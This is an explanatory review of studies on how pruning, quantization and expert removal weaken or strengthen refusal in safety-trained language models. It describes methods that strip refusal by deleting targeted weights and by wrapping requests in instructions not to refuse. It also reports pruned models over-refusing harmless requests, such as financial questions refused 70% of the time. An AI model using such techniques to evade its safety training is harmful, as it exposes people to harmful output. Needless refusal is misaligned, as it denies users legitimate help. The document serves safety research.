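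Removing less than 3% of the weights in this way raised harmful compliance from near 0 to over 90%, while average accuracy on six ordinary tasks fell from 0.58 but stayed above 0.5. Three of the tasks offer two choices and three offer four, so guessing would score about 0.375, and a fall from 0.58 to 0.5 removes about two-fifths of the model's margin over guessing. The removal mostly damaged refusal, but its effect on ordinary ability was not trivial.

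A second method separated refusal from general ability more cleanly. It treats each weight matrix as a sum of simple patterns (4,096 for a typical matrix in this model) and removes a few that matter for refusals but not for ordinary text. In one setting, the model answered 71% of harmful requests, and its accuracy was still 0.58.

Without the set difference, the experiment would have shown only that a badly damaged model doesn't refuse. When Wei and colleagues skipped this step and removed the top-scoring safety weights, the model also lost its safety, but its accuracy fell to about 0.35, no better than guessing. They attribute part of the lost safety to the model's inability to write properly. They also identified refusals by phrase matching, which can count broken text as compliance.

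The ability to recognize harm was again a poor guide to which parts of the model matter for refusal. More than half of the attention heads could distinguish harmful from harmless requests with over 95% accuracy, but removing the most accurate heads damaged ordinary ability more, for the same loss of safety, than removing the weights from the set difference.

Freezing the weights most important to safety does not guarantee that refusal survives further training, apparently because fine-tuning can bypass them. Wei and colleagues froze about two-thirds of the weights, chosen for their importance to safety, while fine-tuning on ordinary instructions. With 100 training examples, harmful compliance still reached 89%, compared with 94% when nothing was frozen. Freezing helped noticeably only with ten examples, where it reduced compliance from 53% to 23%.

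The experiment identifies weights that refusal depends on, but it does not show whether they promote refusal or suppress harmful answers. It also covered only the Llama-2-chat family, whose training may have concentrated refusal in fewer weights than other training methods do.

### Weights behind harmful answers

In *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026) looked for the weights a model needs to write a harmful answer once it no longer refuses. Their method, B-TAP (behavior-targeted attribution and pruning), uses signed importance scores, so it can remove weights that promote harmful answers and keep those that suppress them. It also keeps weights that matter for ordinary tasks.

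They removed only 0.0005% to 0.001% of each model's parameters, or about 40,000 to 80,000 weights in a model with 8 billion. They measured the effect with a classifier that scores answers from 0 to 1 and gives little credit to answers without specific, relevant information. Broken text therefore scores low, which it would not under phrase matching.

Removing these weights greatly reduced harmful answers, even when the researchers started the model's reply with the opening of a compliant answer. With that opening in place, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's score fell from 0.55 to 0.04, and the model often went back to refusing. When the researchers also disabled refusal, the model frequently responded to harmful requests with repetitive or incoherent text, so extra refusal can't explain the whole drop.

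Two controls make the result more convincing. Removing the same number of randomly chosen weights, matched for size and location, changed almost nothing. When Orgad and colleagues used B-TAP on the weights behind factual recall, the model's ability to write harmful answers declined roughly in step with its recall, so the method doesn't isolate every ability this neatly.

Weights that the researchers identified from malware requests alone were also important for producing hate speech and instructions for physical harm. This suggests that different kinds of harmful answers share some mechanisms. The removed weights are not a complete mechanism, though, because a model with only those weights could not write at all.

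Orgad and colleagues also removed the weights at the opposite end of the scale, which most strongly suppress harmful answers. The table shows the results of both removals for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

| Weights removed | Refusal rate | Harmful-answer score | Trivia accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85% | 0.55 | 0.68 |
| Those promoting harmful answers | 99% | 0.04 | 0.64 |
| Those suppressing harmful answers | 6% | 0.73 | 0.67 |

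The researchers wrote the start of the model's replies for the first two harmful-answer scores, but not for the third. The refusal rates in all three rows are for ordinary requests.

A model can lose the ability to give harmful answers but keep refusing, and damage in a different place can make it lose refusal but keep giving harmful answers. In the study of brain injuries, this pattern is called a double dissociation. If only the first case occurred, refusal might just be harder to damage. Since both occur, the two abilities must depend on at least partly different machinery.

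Recognition of harmful requests mostly survived the loss of harmful answers as well. Once the researchers got past its refusals, the pruned Llama model still labeled essentially all harmful requests as harmful, and its explanations of the harm scored 4.2 out of 5, down from 4.6 before pruning. But it also labeled 32% of harmless requests as harmful, up from 2%.

Pruning made the models more cautious in general. Llama's refusal rate on harmless questions about financial advice rose from 2.3% to 70.1%. Qwen2.5-14B apologized in 73.0% of its replies to the same questions, up from none, but usually went on to answer. Orgad and colleagues conclude that some of the removed weights normally inhibit refusal. Damaging such weights would make a model refuse more, as would damaging the known-answer features in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

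### The case for a gate

On one account, refusal is a gate in front of abilities that safety training has left intact. Orgad and colleagues reasoned that a gate should occupy a small part of the network. They removed the weights that refusal depends on from only some consecutive layers, looking for a short run of layers where this would have the same effect as removing them everywhere.

Every model they tried had such a run of layers. It covered 5 of 32 layers in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, 6 of 48 in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct and 7 of 64 in Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, somewhere between the middle third and the upper half of the network. Harmful answers had no comparable bottleneck. The researchers had to prune across half of the layers in Llama to match the full effect, and in the two Qwen models half was not enough.

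Damaging a few layers can break refusal even if those layers can't produce it by themselves. In *Localizing Safety Alignment*, Zong, Mohanty and Krishnamachari (2026) tested more directly whether a few layers can produce refusal, by copying weights from a safety-trained model into a matching model without that training. Their largest test used 100 harmful requests that RealSafe-R1-7B refused and the matching model answered.

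Copying all the MLP weights made the unprotected model refuse 61 of the requests, while copying all the attention weights made it refuse only 8. These add up to less than 100, so some refusals seem to need both kinds of weights. Wei and colleagues had found a related difference in Llama-2-chat, where the weights for safety and for ordinary ability overlapped less in MLPs than in attention.

The most effective group of four MLP layers, layers 8 to 11, produced only 13 refusals on its own. It was still the first choice in all six searches that Zong and colleagues ran, across two pairs of models and three sets of prompts. Refusals rose to 64 when they combined six of the seven groups but fell to 61 with all seven, so weights that support refusal in one combination can reduce it in another. Adding the last group also raised the number of refusals on 100 harmless requests from 23 to 33.

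The two sets of experiments are compatible. Refusal may depend on a narrow stretch of the network and still need many other layers to detect the request and write the reply. Compression could then break refusal by damaging only that stretch, even though the stretch could not produce refusal on its own. The evidence on copying is more limited than the evidence on pruning, because it covers two pairs of models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, and in the second pair no single group of MLP layers produced more than 2 refusals out of 30.

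Other results fit the picture of a gate less well, because some of the weights involved in refusal evidently also help the model reason about harm. Disabling a simple gate should leave a model's understanding of harm unchanged. When Orgad and colleagues removed refusal from Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct using the method from Wei and colleagues, however, the score for its explanations of why requests were harmful fell from 5.0 to 2.4 out of 5. Asked about pirating software, the model objected that "pirate software" might refer to pirate-themed games.

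There may also be more than one way to disable refusal. The method from Wei and colleagues removes about 2,600 times as many weights as the signed method, and in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct the two sets overlapped by only 0.02%. Removing either set made the model comply. It is therefore misleading to talk about *the* safety weights of a model, as if one list contained everything that compression needs to preserve.

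### How training changes the arrangement

Safety training may also reorganize the abilities that refusal blocks. Orgad and colleagues applied B-TAP to public snapshots of the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo-3-7B from successive stages of training. For each snapshot, they measured how much they could reduce harmful answers without lowering trivia accuracy by more than 0.05. A large reduction means that the weights that produce harmful answers are easy to separate from those that support ordinary abilities.

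| Training stage | Reduction with refusal active | Reduction with refusal disabled |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 37.1% | not tested |
| Mid-training | 46.4% | not tested |
| Long-context training | 70.4% | not tested |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 82.4% | 38.5% |
| DPO | 98.0% | 83.1% |
| Reinforcement learning | 99.1% | 72.8% |

Orgad and colleagues found that after supervised fine-tuning, pruning worked largely by strengthening refusal, so much of its effect disappeared when they disabled refusal. After DPO, pruning could directly impair the model's ability to write harmful answers. They propose that training first installs a refusal gate and later concentrates the ability to write such answers in a smaller, more separable set of weights.

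However, the stages differ in more than their safety training, and each builds on the last, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of DPO. Results from Mistral-7B-Instruct, which had no explicit safety training, suggest that ordinary instruction training is not enough. In that model, the reduction was 65.5% with refusal active and only 12.2% with it disabled. Model size also matters. The separation was absent in a Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters and clearest in those with 14 and 32 billion.

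Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, more directly compared three ways of training models to refuse: imitating example answers, imitating answers that include reasoning about safety, and ORPO, a preference method related to DPO. They trained three base models and tested compliance on 420 prompts that included direct and disguised harmful requests, and over-refusal on 250 harmless prompts that look suspicious.

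| Model and measure | Imitation | Imitation with reasoning | ORPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, harmful compliance | 34.3% | 6.7% | 1.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, over-refusal | 59.6% | 42.8% | 34.4% |
| Gemma-2-9B, harmful compliance | 31.0% | 7.9% | 0.0% |
| Gemma-2-9B, over-refusal | 36.0% | 0.8% | 31.6% |
| Qwen3-8B, harmful compliance | 7.4% | 4.3% | 3.8% |
| Qwen3-8B, over-refusal | 62.4% | 24.0% | 32.0% |

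The three methods also affected the models' internals differently. In Llama, the component with the largest effect after plain imitation was a late attention head that suppressed refusal. This head had less influence after training with reasoning, which made one late MLP dominant, and the least after ORPO, which spread the effect over many MLPs. In Llama and Qwen, the refusal direction grew gradually through the network after training with reasoning but peaked in the middle layers after the other two methods.

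This partly supports Lee and colleagues' conjecture that preference training spreads its changes more widely than ordinary fine-tuning. But in Gemma, plain imitation and ORPO both spread refusal fairly evenly across components, so the training method alone doesn't determine the result. Some of ORPO's advantage may also come from its data. ORPO requires pairs of answers, so it was trained on a different set of 11,179 prompts, while the other two methods shared a set of 20,000.

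Two models with similar refusal rates may therefore have quite different weak points. Deleting one component could matter a great deal in a Llama model that learned by imitation and much less in one trained with ORPO. In the imitation-trained model, deleting the dominant attention head might even increase refusals.

### Erased, suppressed or outcompeted

Erasure fits the evidence worst of the three possible results of safety training. Models from several families give specific harmful answers as soon as researchers disable refusal, without further training. Even after Orgad and colleagues pruned the weights behind harmful answers, fine-tuning on a few examples restored much of the ability to produce them, though the recovered answers often lacked usable detail. Safety training may remove some knowledge in particular cases, but erasure can't be how these models refuse in general.

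Deciding between suppression and competition is harder, but two findings favor competition. Adding the refusal direction makes a model refuse requests that have no harmful answer to suppress. And in the models that Orgad and colleagues pruned, refusal took over when harmful answers became weaker, as one would expect if the two had been competing.

The best evidence for suppression comes from two attempts by Orgad and colleagues to disable refusal. They first removed the weights that most strongly promote refusal text, which did not work well. They succeeded when they instead removed the weights that most strongly suppress harmful answers. If models refused simply because refusal text had a high score of its own, the first approach should have been at least as effective.

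Another explanation is that the importance scores may have picked out the wrong refusal weights. The scores depend on the gradient, which shrinks when a model is already confident, and a safety-trained model is usually very confident when it refuses. In the two-weight example from the previous section, the gradient was −0.5 when behavior B had a probability of 50%. At 99% it would be −0.01, and the scores would be a poor guide to what happens when a weight is removed. The scores for harmful answers don't show whether refusal works by suppression either, because they come from probabilities, which can't distinguish suppression from competition.

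The evidence strongly supports suppression in the loose sense that refusal keeps the model from using an ability it still has. Suppression in the strict sense, where a component lowers the harmful answer's own score, is plausible but unproven. Some weights could also promote refusal while others inhibit the harmful answer.

The experiments mostly identify parts of a model whose loss changes refusal. They don't trace the full path from a harmful request to the words "I cannot". The researchers also searched for the weights whose removal did the most damage, which ordinary compression does not do. Removing an equal number of random weights had almost no effect, so compression won't necessarily destroy the small critical set first. But common pruning methods delete half of a model's weights, so they are likely to remove some of that set. They will also remove weights that harmful answers depend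 on, and whether the model then refuses less, refuses more or stops making sense depends on which losses are greater.

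## What pruning does to refusal

Pruning for size deletes the weights with the lowest importance scores, regardless of what those weights do. Refusal should degrade more than other abilities only if the scores undervalue the weights it depends on. Calibration text could cause this because it seldom contains requests that a model would refuse.

### How calibration text decides which weights survive

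Suppose one output has two weights and Wanda must delete one of them. The refusal weight, 0.5, multiplies a signal that is 6 on the tokens of a harmful request and 0.1 on all other text. The ordinary weight, 0.4, multiplies a signal that is always 1. Wanda multiplies each weight by the norm of its input, which is the square root of the sum of the squared values over all calibration tokens. With 1,000 tokens, the scores are:

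| Calibration text | Score of refusal weight | Score of ordinary weight | Wanda deletes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 ordinary tokens | 1.6 | 12.6 | refusal weight |
| 900 ordinary and 100 harmful tokens | 30.0 | 12.6 | ordinary weight |

Deleting the refusal weight is correct for ordinary text, where it adds only 0.05 to the output and the ordinary weight adds 0.4. But on a harmful request, the refusal weight would have added 3.

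Squaring gives large values extra influence, so 18 harmful tokens in a thousand are enough to save the refusal weight in this example. But Wanda removes a fixed share of the weights feeding each output, so for every weight that safety text saves, it removes another. Real refusal signals also mix with signals that ordinary text activates, so calibration should have a smaller effect than it does here.

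### Deleting half the weights of two Llama models

To test the effect of calibration, Chhabra and Khalili used Wanda to remove half of the weights from Llama-2-7B-Chat and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, with one of two calibration sets. The safety set paired harmful requests with Llama-2's refusals, and the ordinary set contained everyday instructions without safety-related prompts. They also applied magnitude pruning, which uses no calibration text, but it damaged Llama-3 so badly that they left that model out.

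The tests used phrase matching to measure harmful compliance on 100 requests. Some tests left out the chat template, the markers that show a chat model where the user's message ends and its reply begins. Some also changed how the model sampled its words, or added text designed to prevent refusal.

| Model | Plain request, no template | Altered sampling, no template | Altered sampling, with template | Added strings, with template |
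|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2, unpruned | 16% | 27% | 0.6% | 9% |
| Llama-2, Wanda, safety text | 17% | 26% | 0% | 13% |
| Llama-2, Wanda, ordinary text | 17% | 31.6% | 2.2% | 24% |
| Llama-2, magnitude | 60% | 49.6% | 1% | 35% |
| Llama-3, unpruned | 1% | 4.6% | 5.4% | 1% |
| Llama-3, Wanda, safety text | 1% | 7.6% | 7.0% | 4% |
| Llama-3, Wanda, ordinary text | 4% | 12% | 11.2% | 13% |

As the example predicts, safety text led to lower compliance than ordinary text in seven of the eight comparisons. Compliance was the same in the other. Average accuracy on five ordinary tasks was slightly lower with safety text than with ordinary text, at 59.5% versus 61.2% for Llama-2 and 61.4% versus 61.7% for Llama-3. The calibration and test requests did not overlap, but both came from the AdvBench benchmark, so safety text might help less with harmful requests that look different.

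The magnitude-pruned model complied with 60% of requests only when the chat template was missing. With the template and altered sampling, it complied with 1%. It also had the lowest accuracy of the pruned Llama-2 models, 53.6%, so some of the apparent compliance may be incoherent text. The results for added strings are more worrying, because the template was present and the Wanda models still worked fairly well. None of the tests covers the most common situation, a plain request in the chat template with normal sampling.

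### Did the refusal direction move?

Chhabra and Khalili then recomputed the refusal direction in each compressed model and found that a single direction still controlled refusal in each one. Removing it made the models comply with harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. So pruning had not destroyed the mechanism, but the new direction often differed from the original. The table shows the cosine of the angle between the two, including for models that they quantized to 8 bits with AWQ and LLM.int8().

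| Compression | Llama-2 | Llama-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Wanda, safety text | 0.351 | 0.732 |
| Wanda, ordinary text | 0.539 | 0.902 |
| Magnitude | 0.337 | not tested |
| LLM.int8() | 0.996 | 0.990 |
| AWQ | 0.996 | 0.994 |

They conclude that the change of direction is why pruned models lose safety and quantized models mostly don't. Both kinds of compression halve the memory for the weights, at least in theory, but rounding to 8 bits changes the model much less than deleting half the weights. The comparison is therefore weak evidence about coarser quantization.

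The paper's results fit this explanation poorly. Llama-2 had almost the same similarity after Wanda with safety text (0.351) as after magnitude pruning (0.337), but it complied with 17% of plain requests after the first and 60% after the second. The comparison between calibration sets contradicts it more directly. In both models, calibrating on safety text moved the direction further than calibrating on ordinary text did, yet it preserved refusal better.

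Some of the apparent movement may come from how Chhabra and Khalili chose the directions. For each model, they searched many layers and token positions for the direction that controlled refusal best. In the original Llama-2 they took it from layer 14 at the last token, and in the magnitude-pruned version from layer 12, four tokens earlier. Directions from two different places could have a low cosine similarity even in an unpruned model, and they don't report that comparison. Only one pruned model, Llama-3 with ordinary text, kept the same layer and position. It had the highest similarity of the pruned models, 0.902, but its compliance still rose on all four tests.

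The refusal direction can also rotate without weakening refusal if the layers that use it change to match. The strength of the signal along that direction may matter more. For example, if a model refuses when the signal exceeds 5, and pruning reduces the signal on harmful requests from 8 to 4, the model will stop refusing them even if the direction hasn't changed.

### Repairing a pruned model with AIRD

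Chhabra and Khalili's repair, AIRD (Artificially Inducing Refusal Direction), acts on the strength of the signal. It changes the matrices through which one layer's attention and MLP write to the residual stream. For each such matrix $W$ in the pruned model,

$$W_{\text{new}} = W + \alpha\, r r^{\top} W,$$

where $r$ is the refusal direction of the original model and $\alpha$ is 0.01 for the MLP and 0.02 for attention. The part of the layer's output that lies along $r$ becomes $1 + \alpha\lVert r\rVert^2$ times as large, and the rest stays the same. If $r$ has a length of 5, an $\alpha$ of 0.02 makes that part 50% larger. If the pruned layer no longer writes anything along $r$, AIRD has nothing to amplify.

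The repair takes less than ten seconds. It lowered most of the 20 compliance rates, by up to 41% of their value after pruning, though one rose slightly. For Llama-2 pruned with ordinary calibration text, a 41% reduction lowers compliance with requests that have added strings from 24% to about 14%, compared with 9% before pruning. After magnitude pruning, a 20% reduction still leaves compliance with plain requests at about 48%, three times the original rate. The smallest changes are hard to interpret. For example, Llama-3 pruned with safety text complied with one plain request in 100, and a single run can't reduce that by the reported 18.4%.

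Average accuracy on the five ordinary tasks changed by less than a percentage point in every model. Chhabra and Khalili did not measure over-refusal, which is an obvious risk of amplifying a refusal signal.

AIRD gives another reason to doubt that the angle was the problem. It reduced compliance but hardly turned the refusal direction back towards the original, since the directions before and after the repair had a cosine similarity of at least 0.991.

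### Removing whole layers

Depth pruning deletes entire layers. In *What Breaks and What Comes Back* (2026), Dhoka, Pandhare and colleagues applied it to four chat models with 1.2 to 1.7 billion parameters. They scored each layer by one minus the cosine similarity between the residual stream before and after it, then deleted the layers that changed the stream least. They removed 2 of 16 layers from Llama-3.2-1B and OLMo-2-1B, 4 of 24 from SmolLM2-1.7B, and 7 of 28 from Qwen2.5-1.5B.

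The models refused between 66% and 97% of 100 unsafe prompts before pruning, and between 29% and 51% afterwards. Calibrating on ordinary text can't fully explain the drop, because 21 of the 126 calibration examples came from a set that included harmful requests.

Other abilities fell even further. The table shows how much of each original score remained, after correcting for guessing where that matters.

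| Ability | Llama | Qwen | SmolLM2 | OLMo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calling functions correctly | 0% | 0% | 5% | 4% |
| Math | 7% | 0% | 6% | 2% |
| Producing valid structured data | 6% | 4% | 21% | 49% |
| General knowledge | −5% | 24% | 68% | 9% |
| Telling unsafe prompts from harmless ones | 39% | 37% | 29% | 64% |
| Following instructions | 43% | 20% | 33% | 66% |

The fifth row is based on a balanced score, the average of the share of unsafe prompts refused and the share of harmless prompts answered. A model that refuses both kinds at the same rate scores 0.5, and correcting for this baseline leaves the gap between the two refusal rates. Before pruning, Qwen refused 97% of unsafe prompts and 51% of harmless ones, a gap of 46 percentage points. Pruning reduced the gap to about 17 points, 37% of its original size.

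Refusal was therefore one of the abilities that depth pruning damaged least, contrary to what we would expect if pruning destroyed suppressive components before capabilities. The tests may exaggerate the difference, because a function call fails if one argument is wrong, while a refusal counts as soon as the model produces a stock phrase. Even so, these results give no sign that refusal is unusually fragile.

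It is also unclear how dangerous the pruned models were, because Dhoka and colleagues did not judge whether the answers were harmful. They only checked the first 300 characters for refusal phrases. A model that can barely produce a valid function call might also fail to give useful instructions for anything else. Misclassified refusals probably don't explain much of the drop in refusals. The phrase matcher missed 12% of refusals, but its labels matched a human reader's on 92% of a sample of 240 responses.

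Lighter pruning can do much less damage. With one layer removed, Llama kept at least 75% of its original score on every ability except math, where it kept 35%. Those figures are not corrected for guessing.

### Retraining after pruning

Developers usually follow depth pruning with a short round of training. Dhoka and colleagues trained each pruned model on answers written by its unpruned version. When they divided one million tokens equally among six sets of examples, including one for safety, the balanced refusal score returned to between 96% and 104% of its original value. Math, which pruning had damaged more than refusal, recovered to only 15% to 38%.

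The choice of training data made a large difference, though. The researchers also tested a planning method that used short trial runs to decide how to divide the tokens, and for Qwen it assigned none to the safety set. The retrained model refused only 50% of unsafe prompts and 6% of harmless ones, compared with 97% and 51% before pruning. Its balanced score was 0.72, almost the same as the original 0.73, so someone who looked only at that score would have thought refusal had fully recovered.

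A planned mixture had a similar effect on SmolLM2. The resulting model refused 43% of unsafe prompts and 8% of harmless ones, compared with 75% and 21% after training on equal shares.

Adding safety examples can also restore old faults. After retraining on equal shares of safety and other examples, Qwen was again refusing harmless prompts, 59% of them in all. Training on 4.48 million tokens lowered that rate only to 52%.

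### Pruning that makes a model more cautious

Damage to a model can also increase refusal, and Hasan and colleagues presented pruning as a way to make models safer in 2024. Si, Li and colleagues (2026) developed a more targeted version in *Pruning Unsafe Tickets*. They used a form of Wanda to score each weight twice, once on unsafe answers that the model itself had written and once on safe answers, and divided the first score by the second. The weight's size is a factor in both scores, so it cancels out, and the ratio depends almost entirely on how active the weight's input is during unsafe answers compared with safe ones.

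They then pruned one part of the network at a time, recalculating the scores as they went, until they had removed about 3% of the weights. The table compares the models before and after their most thorough search. Usefulness is a score out of 10 for the quality of ordinary answers.

| Model | Unsafe answers | Over-refusal | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 22.8% → 1.2% | 22.7% → 46.0% | 8.07 → 7.13 |
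| Mistral-Nemo (12B) | 24.2% → 4.3% | 17.7% → 25.3% | 8.78 → 7.67 |
| Mistral-Small (23B) | 15.8% → 3.8% | 16.3% → 24.3% | 8.90 → 8.06 |

The models became much safer but also more cautious in general, and over-refusal doubled in Mistral-7B. Orgad and colleagues saw a similar side effect when they pruned the weights behind harmful answers. This pruning also reduced harmful answers under five further types of attack.

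Si and colleagues also found that the pruned Mistral-7B predicted the text of unsafe requests about as well as before pruning, so it probably still understood them. But it gave a much lower probability to the first token of an unsafe answer and a higher probability to typical refusals. Such changes in answer probabilities are consistent with both suppression and competition.

The gradual search was important. When Si and colleagues removed 3% of the weights uniformly in one pass, unsafe answers fell only to 11.2% and usefulness dropped sharply to 2.70.

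### Pruning to reduce over-refusal

Refusals of harmless requests may depend on some of the same weights as proper refusals. Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *ProSafePrune*, tried to remove the former without the latter. For selected layers, they found the main directions in the outputs for three kinds of request: harmless, harmful, and harmless but alarming, such as a question about how to kill the lights in a room. They then changed each weight matrix to

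$$W' = (I - \lambda\,\Omega)\,W, \qquad \Omega = (I - \Pi_{\text{harmless}})\,\Pi_{\text{harmful}}\,\Pi_{\text{alarming}},$$

where each $\Pi$ keeps only the part of an output that lies along the directions for that kind of request, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the change.

Suppose an output has three numbers. The first is active on harmless and alarming requests, the second on alarming and harmful ones, and the third only on harmful ones. Then $\Omega$ selects only the second. With $\lambda = 1$, the method deletes it, and the model can still use the third to recognize harmful requests. Without the last factor, $\Pi_{\text{alarming}}$, the method would delete the third as well.

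Chen and colleagues tested both versions on Llama-2-7B. The first two columns show the share of harmless requests that sound alarming which the model answered on two benchmarks, and the last two show the share of harmful requests it refused.

| Version | Answered, OR-Bench | Answered, PHTest | Refused, AdvBench | Refused, JailbreakBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 11.0% | 61.5% | 100% | 96% |
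| Full method | 73.0% | 94.5% | 98.5% | 94% |
| Without the last factor | 90.5% | 96.5% | 79.5% | 71% |

The full method removed most of the over-refusal but made the model slightly less safe. Scores on three ordinary benchmarks rose by 2.5 to 4 points. But with a slightly less selective deletion, the model failed to refuse 20.5% of the harmful requests on AdvBench and 29% on JailbreakBench. Pruning for size doesn't separate these signals, so it could damage either one.

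### Removing experts

Many large models now use a mixture of experts. Each layer has many separate MLPs, called experts, instead of one, and a small network called a router selects a few of them for each token. All the experts have to stay in memory, so permanently deleting some can save a lot of memory. Tseng, Kaul and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Higher-Order Pruning of Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Language Models* that deleting half the experts of Qwen3.5-122B would cut its memory use from about 240 gigabytes to 125.

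Developers of these methods usually don't report how the methods affect refusal. Tseng and colleagues tested math, coding, reasoning, instruction-following, knowledge and truthfulness. In *FN-Prune*, Li and Xu (2027) measured error in predicting text and accuracy on four tasks.

The scoring rule could also matter for refusal. Li and Xu calibrate on WikiText-2, a set of Wikipedia articles, and score each expert by how much removing it would disturb the next layer's input, averaged over all tokens. An expert that handles half of the tokens and causes a disturbance of 1 on each scores 0.5, while one that handles a thousandth of the tokens and causes a disturbance of 20 on each scores 0.02. If the second expert mainly contributed to refusals, this rule would still remove it before the other. The method of Tseng and colleagues averages only over the tokens that use an expert, so it doesn't penalize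 an expert for being rarely used. But the few ordinary tokens that reach such an expert may still be a poor guide to what it does on harmful requests.

Some experts seem to matter much more for refusal than others. According to *SAFEx* (2025), disabling 12 of the 6,144 experts in Qwen3-30B-A3B lowered its refusal rate by 22%. Those 12 were chosen as the most important for refusal, so the result doesn't show what pruning to reduce model size would do.

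Few studies have measured refusal after permanent expert pruning. *Unmasking the Hidden Fairness, Bias, and Safety Costs of Compression* (Szentmiklossy, 2026) deals with compressed mixture-of-experts models. *SafeStart* (Baghaei Potraghloo, Shokoufa and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Szentmiklossy and colleagues for the finding that permanent compression of such models degrades safety.

Their own experiments provide detailed figures for a related shortcut, which keeps all the model's experts but uses fewer for each token. They tested nine models using about two-thirds of the usual number of experts per token. The table shows harmful compliance on 472 requests, before and after the change, for the seven models in their main comparison. They presented each request both plainly and wrapped in instructions not to refuse.

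| Model | Plain requests | With instructions not to refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5-MoE | 7.6% → 7.6% | 46.6% → 65.0% |
| OLMoE | 3.4% → 2.8% | 24.2% → 33.7% |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 12.3% → 15.7% | 43.6% → 50.2% |
| Ling-lite-1.5 | 8.7% → 9.5% | 41.7% → 42.5% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 1.7% → 1.1% | 6.6% → 6.0% |
| Qwen3-30B | 1.3% → 1.3% | 10.0% → 5.8% |
| Moonlight-16B | 37.3% → 32.4% | 86.9% → 81.6% |

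With the instructions not to refuse, compliance rose significantly in the first three models, although their accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell by less than two points. Human readers confirmed most of the increase in Qwen1.5-MoE and put it at 13.6 points when counting only clearly harmful answers. These three models show the pattern people worry about, in which refusal weakens but scores on the usual tests hardly change. However, plain requests would have revealed little of this weakening, and the last two models became safer.

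Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues also found that using fewer experts moved the residual stream at the end of the prompt along the refusal direction, towards values typical of harmless requests. Restoring the stream's original position along that direction removed 97% of the increase in compliance that came from the first generated token in Qwen1.5-MoE, and 71% in OLMoE. Doing the same along random directions had no such effect. In these two models, a weaker signal along an unchanged direction was enough to explain most of that increase.

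The signal weakens for different reasons in different models. A mixture-of-experts layer adds up its experts' outputs, each multiplied by a weight from the router. Some models rescale these weights to a fixed total. In models that don't, using fewer experts makes the sum smaller. In OLMoE and DeepSeek-V2-Lite, this shrinkage alone raised compliance, but dropping the experts without the shrinkage did not. In Qwen1.5-MoE, each change raised it on its own.

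A permanently pruned model still uses its normal number of experts for each token, chosen from those that remain, so its layers should shrink less. But pruning could also remove an expert that refusal depends on. In the three affected models, using all the experts for the prompt and the first eight tokens of the answer brought compliance to within 1.3 points of the original. A pruned model can't use this remedy because some of its experts have been deleted.

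## What quantization does to refusal

Quantization changes almost every weight slightly but deletes none. This could weaken refusal even in a model with no suppressive components. Rounding could erase the small changes that safety training made to the weights, or change the outcome when refusing was only slightly more likely than answering.

### Rounding a small change

Suppose a format can store only values 0.01 apart, and safety training raised a weight by 0.0005. (Both numbers are only an illustration.) The old and new values usually round to the same stored value, so the change disappears. But if the old value was just below a rounding boundary, the new one lands on the other side, and the stored value jumps by a full step. For a step of $D$ and a smaller change of $d$, the chance of a jump is

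$$\frac{d}{D} = \frac{0.0005}{0.01} = 5\%,$$

assuming the old value was equally likely to lie anywhere between two boundaries. So 95% of such weights lose their change completely, and the other 5% move 20 times as far as training moved them.

What the model keeps depends on how the changes add up. Take a neuron with 4,096 inputs, each either 1 or −1. If training moved every weight in the direction that matches its input, the changes add 4,096 × 0.0005, or about 2.05, to the neuron's total. After rounding, about 205 weights move by 0.01 each, which again makes 2.05. The number that jump varies by chance, and this adds noise with a standard deviation of

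$$D\sqrt{n\,\tfrac{d}{D}\left(1-\tfrac{d}{D}\right)} = 0.01\sqrt{4096 \times 0.05 \times 0.95} \approx 0.14.$$

The total change is about 15 times as large as the noise, so it survives. If the individual changes have no consistent relation to the input, they mostly cancel, and their total is typically only 0.0005 × √4096, or about 0.03. The noise is still 0.14, more than four times as large, so the change is lost.

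On a plainly harmful request, the weight changes behind refusal should mostly reinforce each other, because training pushed the weights the same way on many similar requests. The many tiny changes that DPO made in GPT2-medium may therefore survive rounding better than their size suggests, at least on text like the training examples. An unfamiliar request matches the changes less well. If 55% of them match the input and 45% oppose it, their total is about 0.2, not much more than the rounding noise.

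A small change is less likely to survive when the original weights already sit exactly on the grid, as they do when someone adds a fine-tuning update to a model in its stored format. Any change smaller than half a step then vanishes. *Fix How It Acts, Not How It Thinks* (2026) found that only 34% of the overall size of a deliberately small update survived in the stored weights, and that the update's direction changed too.

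### Refusals that win narrowly

The other explanation concerns the decision itself. Suppose refusal leads the harmful answer by a margin $m$, and compression adds a random error to that margin. If the error follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) with standard deviation $s$, the chance that the decision flips is

$$P(\text{flip}) = \Phi\!\left(-\frac{m}{s}\right),$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a standard normal distribution below $z$. A refusal that leads by twice the noise flips 2.3% of the time, and one that leads by exactly the noise flips 15.9% of the time. Two models could both refuse every harmful request before compression and still differ greatly afterwards, because a refusal rate doesn't show how narrowly the refusals won.

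Random errors can also change the overall refusal rate. Suppose a model refuses 95 of 100 harmful requests, and quantization flips 10% of its refusals and 10% of its answers. On average, it starts answering 9.5 requests and stops answering 0.5, so compliance rises from 5% to 14%. On harmless requests, which the model usually answers, the same noise would increase refusals. This assumes that answers and refusals are equally close to the decision threshold, which need not be true.

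The most thorough test of the formula used reward models, which score answers during training and don't refuse anything. In *The Vulnerability Window*, Shewale, Kumar and Yadav (2026) quantized eight of them to 4 bits and checked which of two answers each model scored higher. One model's accuracy barely moved, from 88.41% to 88.38%, but 119 of its 2,985 choices changed, 60 from right to wrong and 59 from wrong to right. Across the models that output a single score, between 89% and 100% of the changes were in comparisons where the original margin was less than twice the noise. The share of comparisons with margins that small fell from 24.9% in a model with 0.6 billion parameters to 7.0% in one with 8 billion, which would make small models more fragile.

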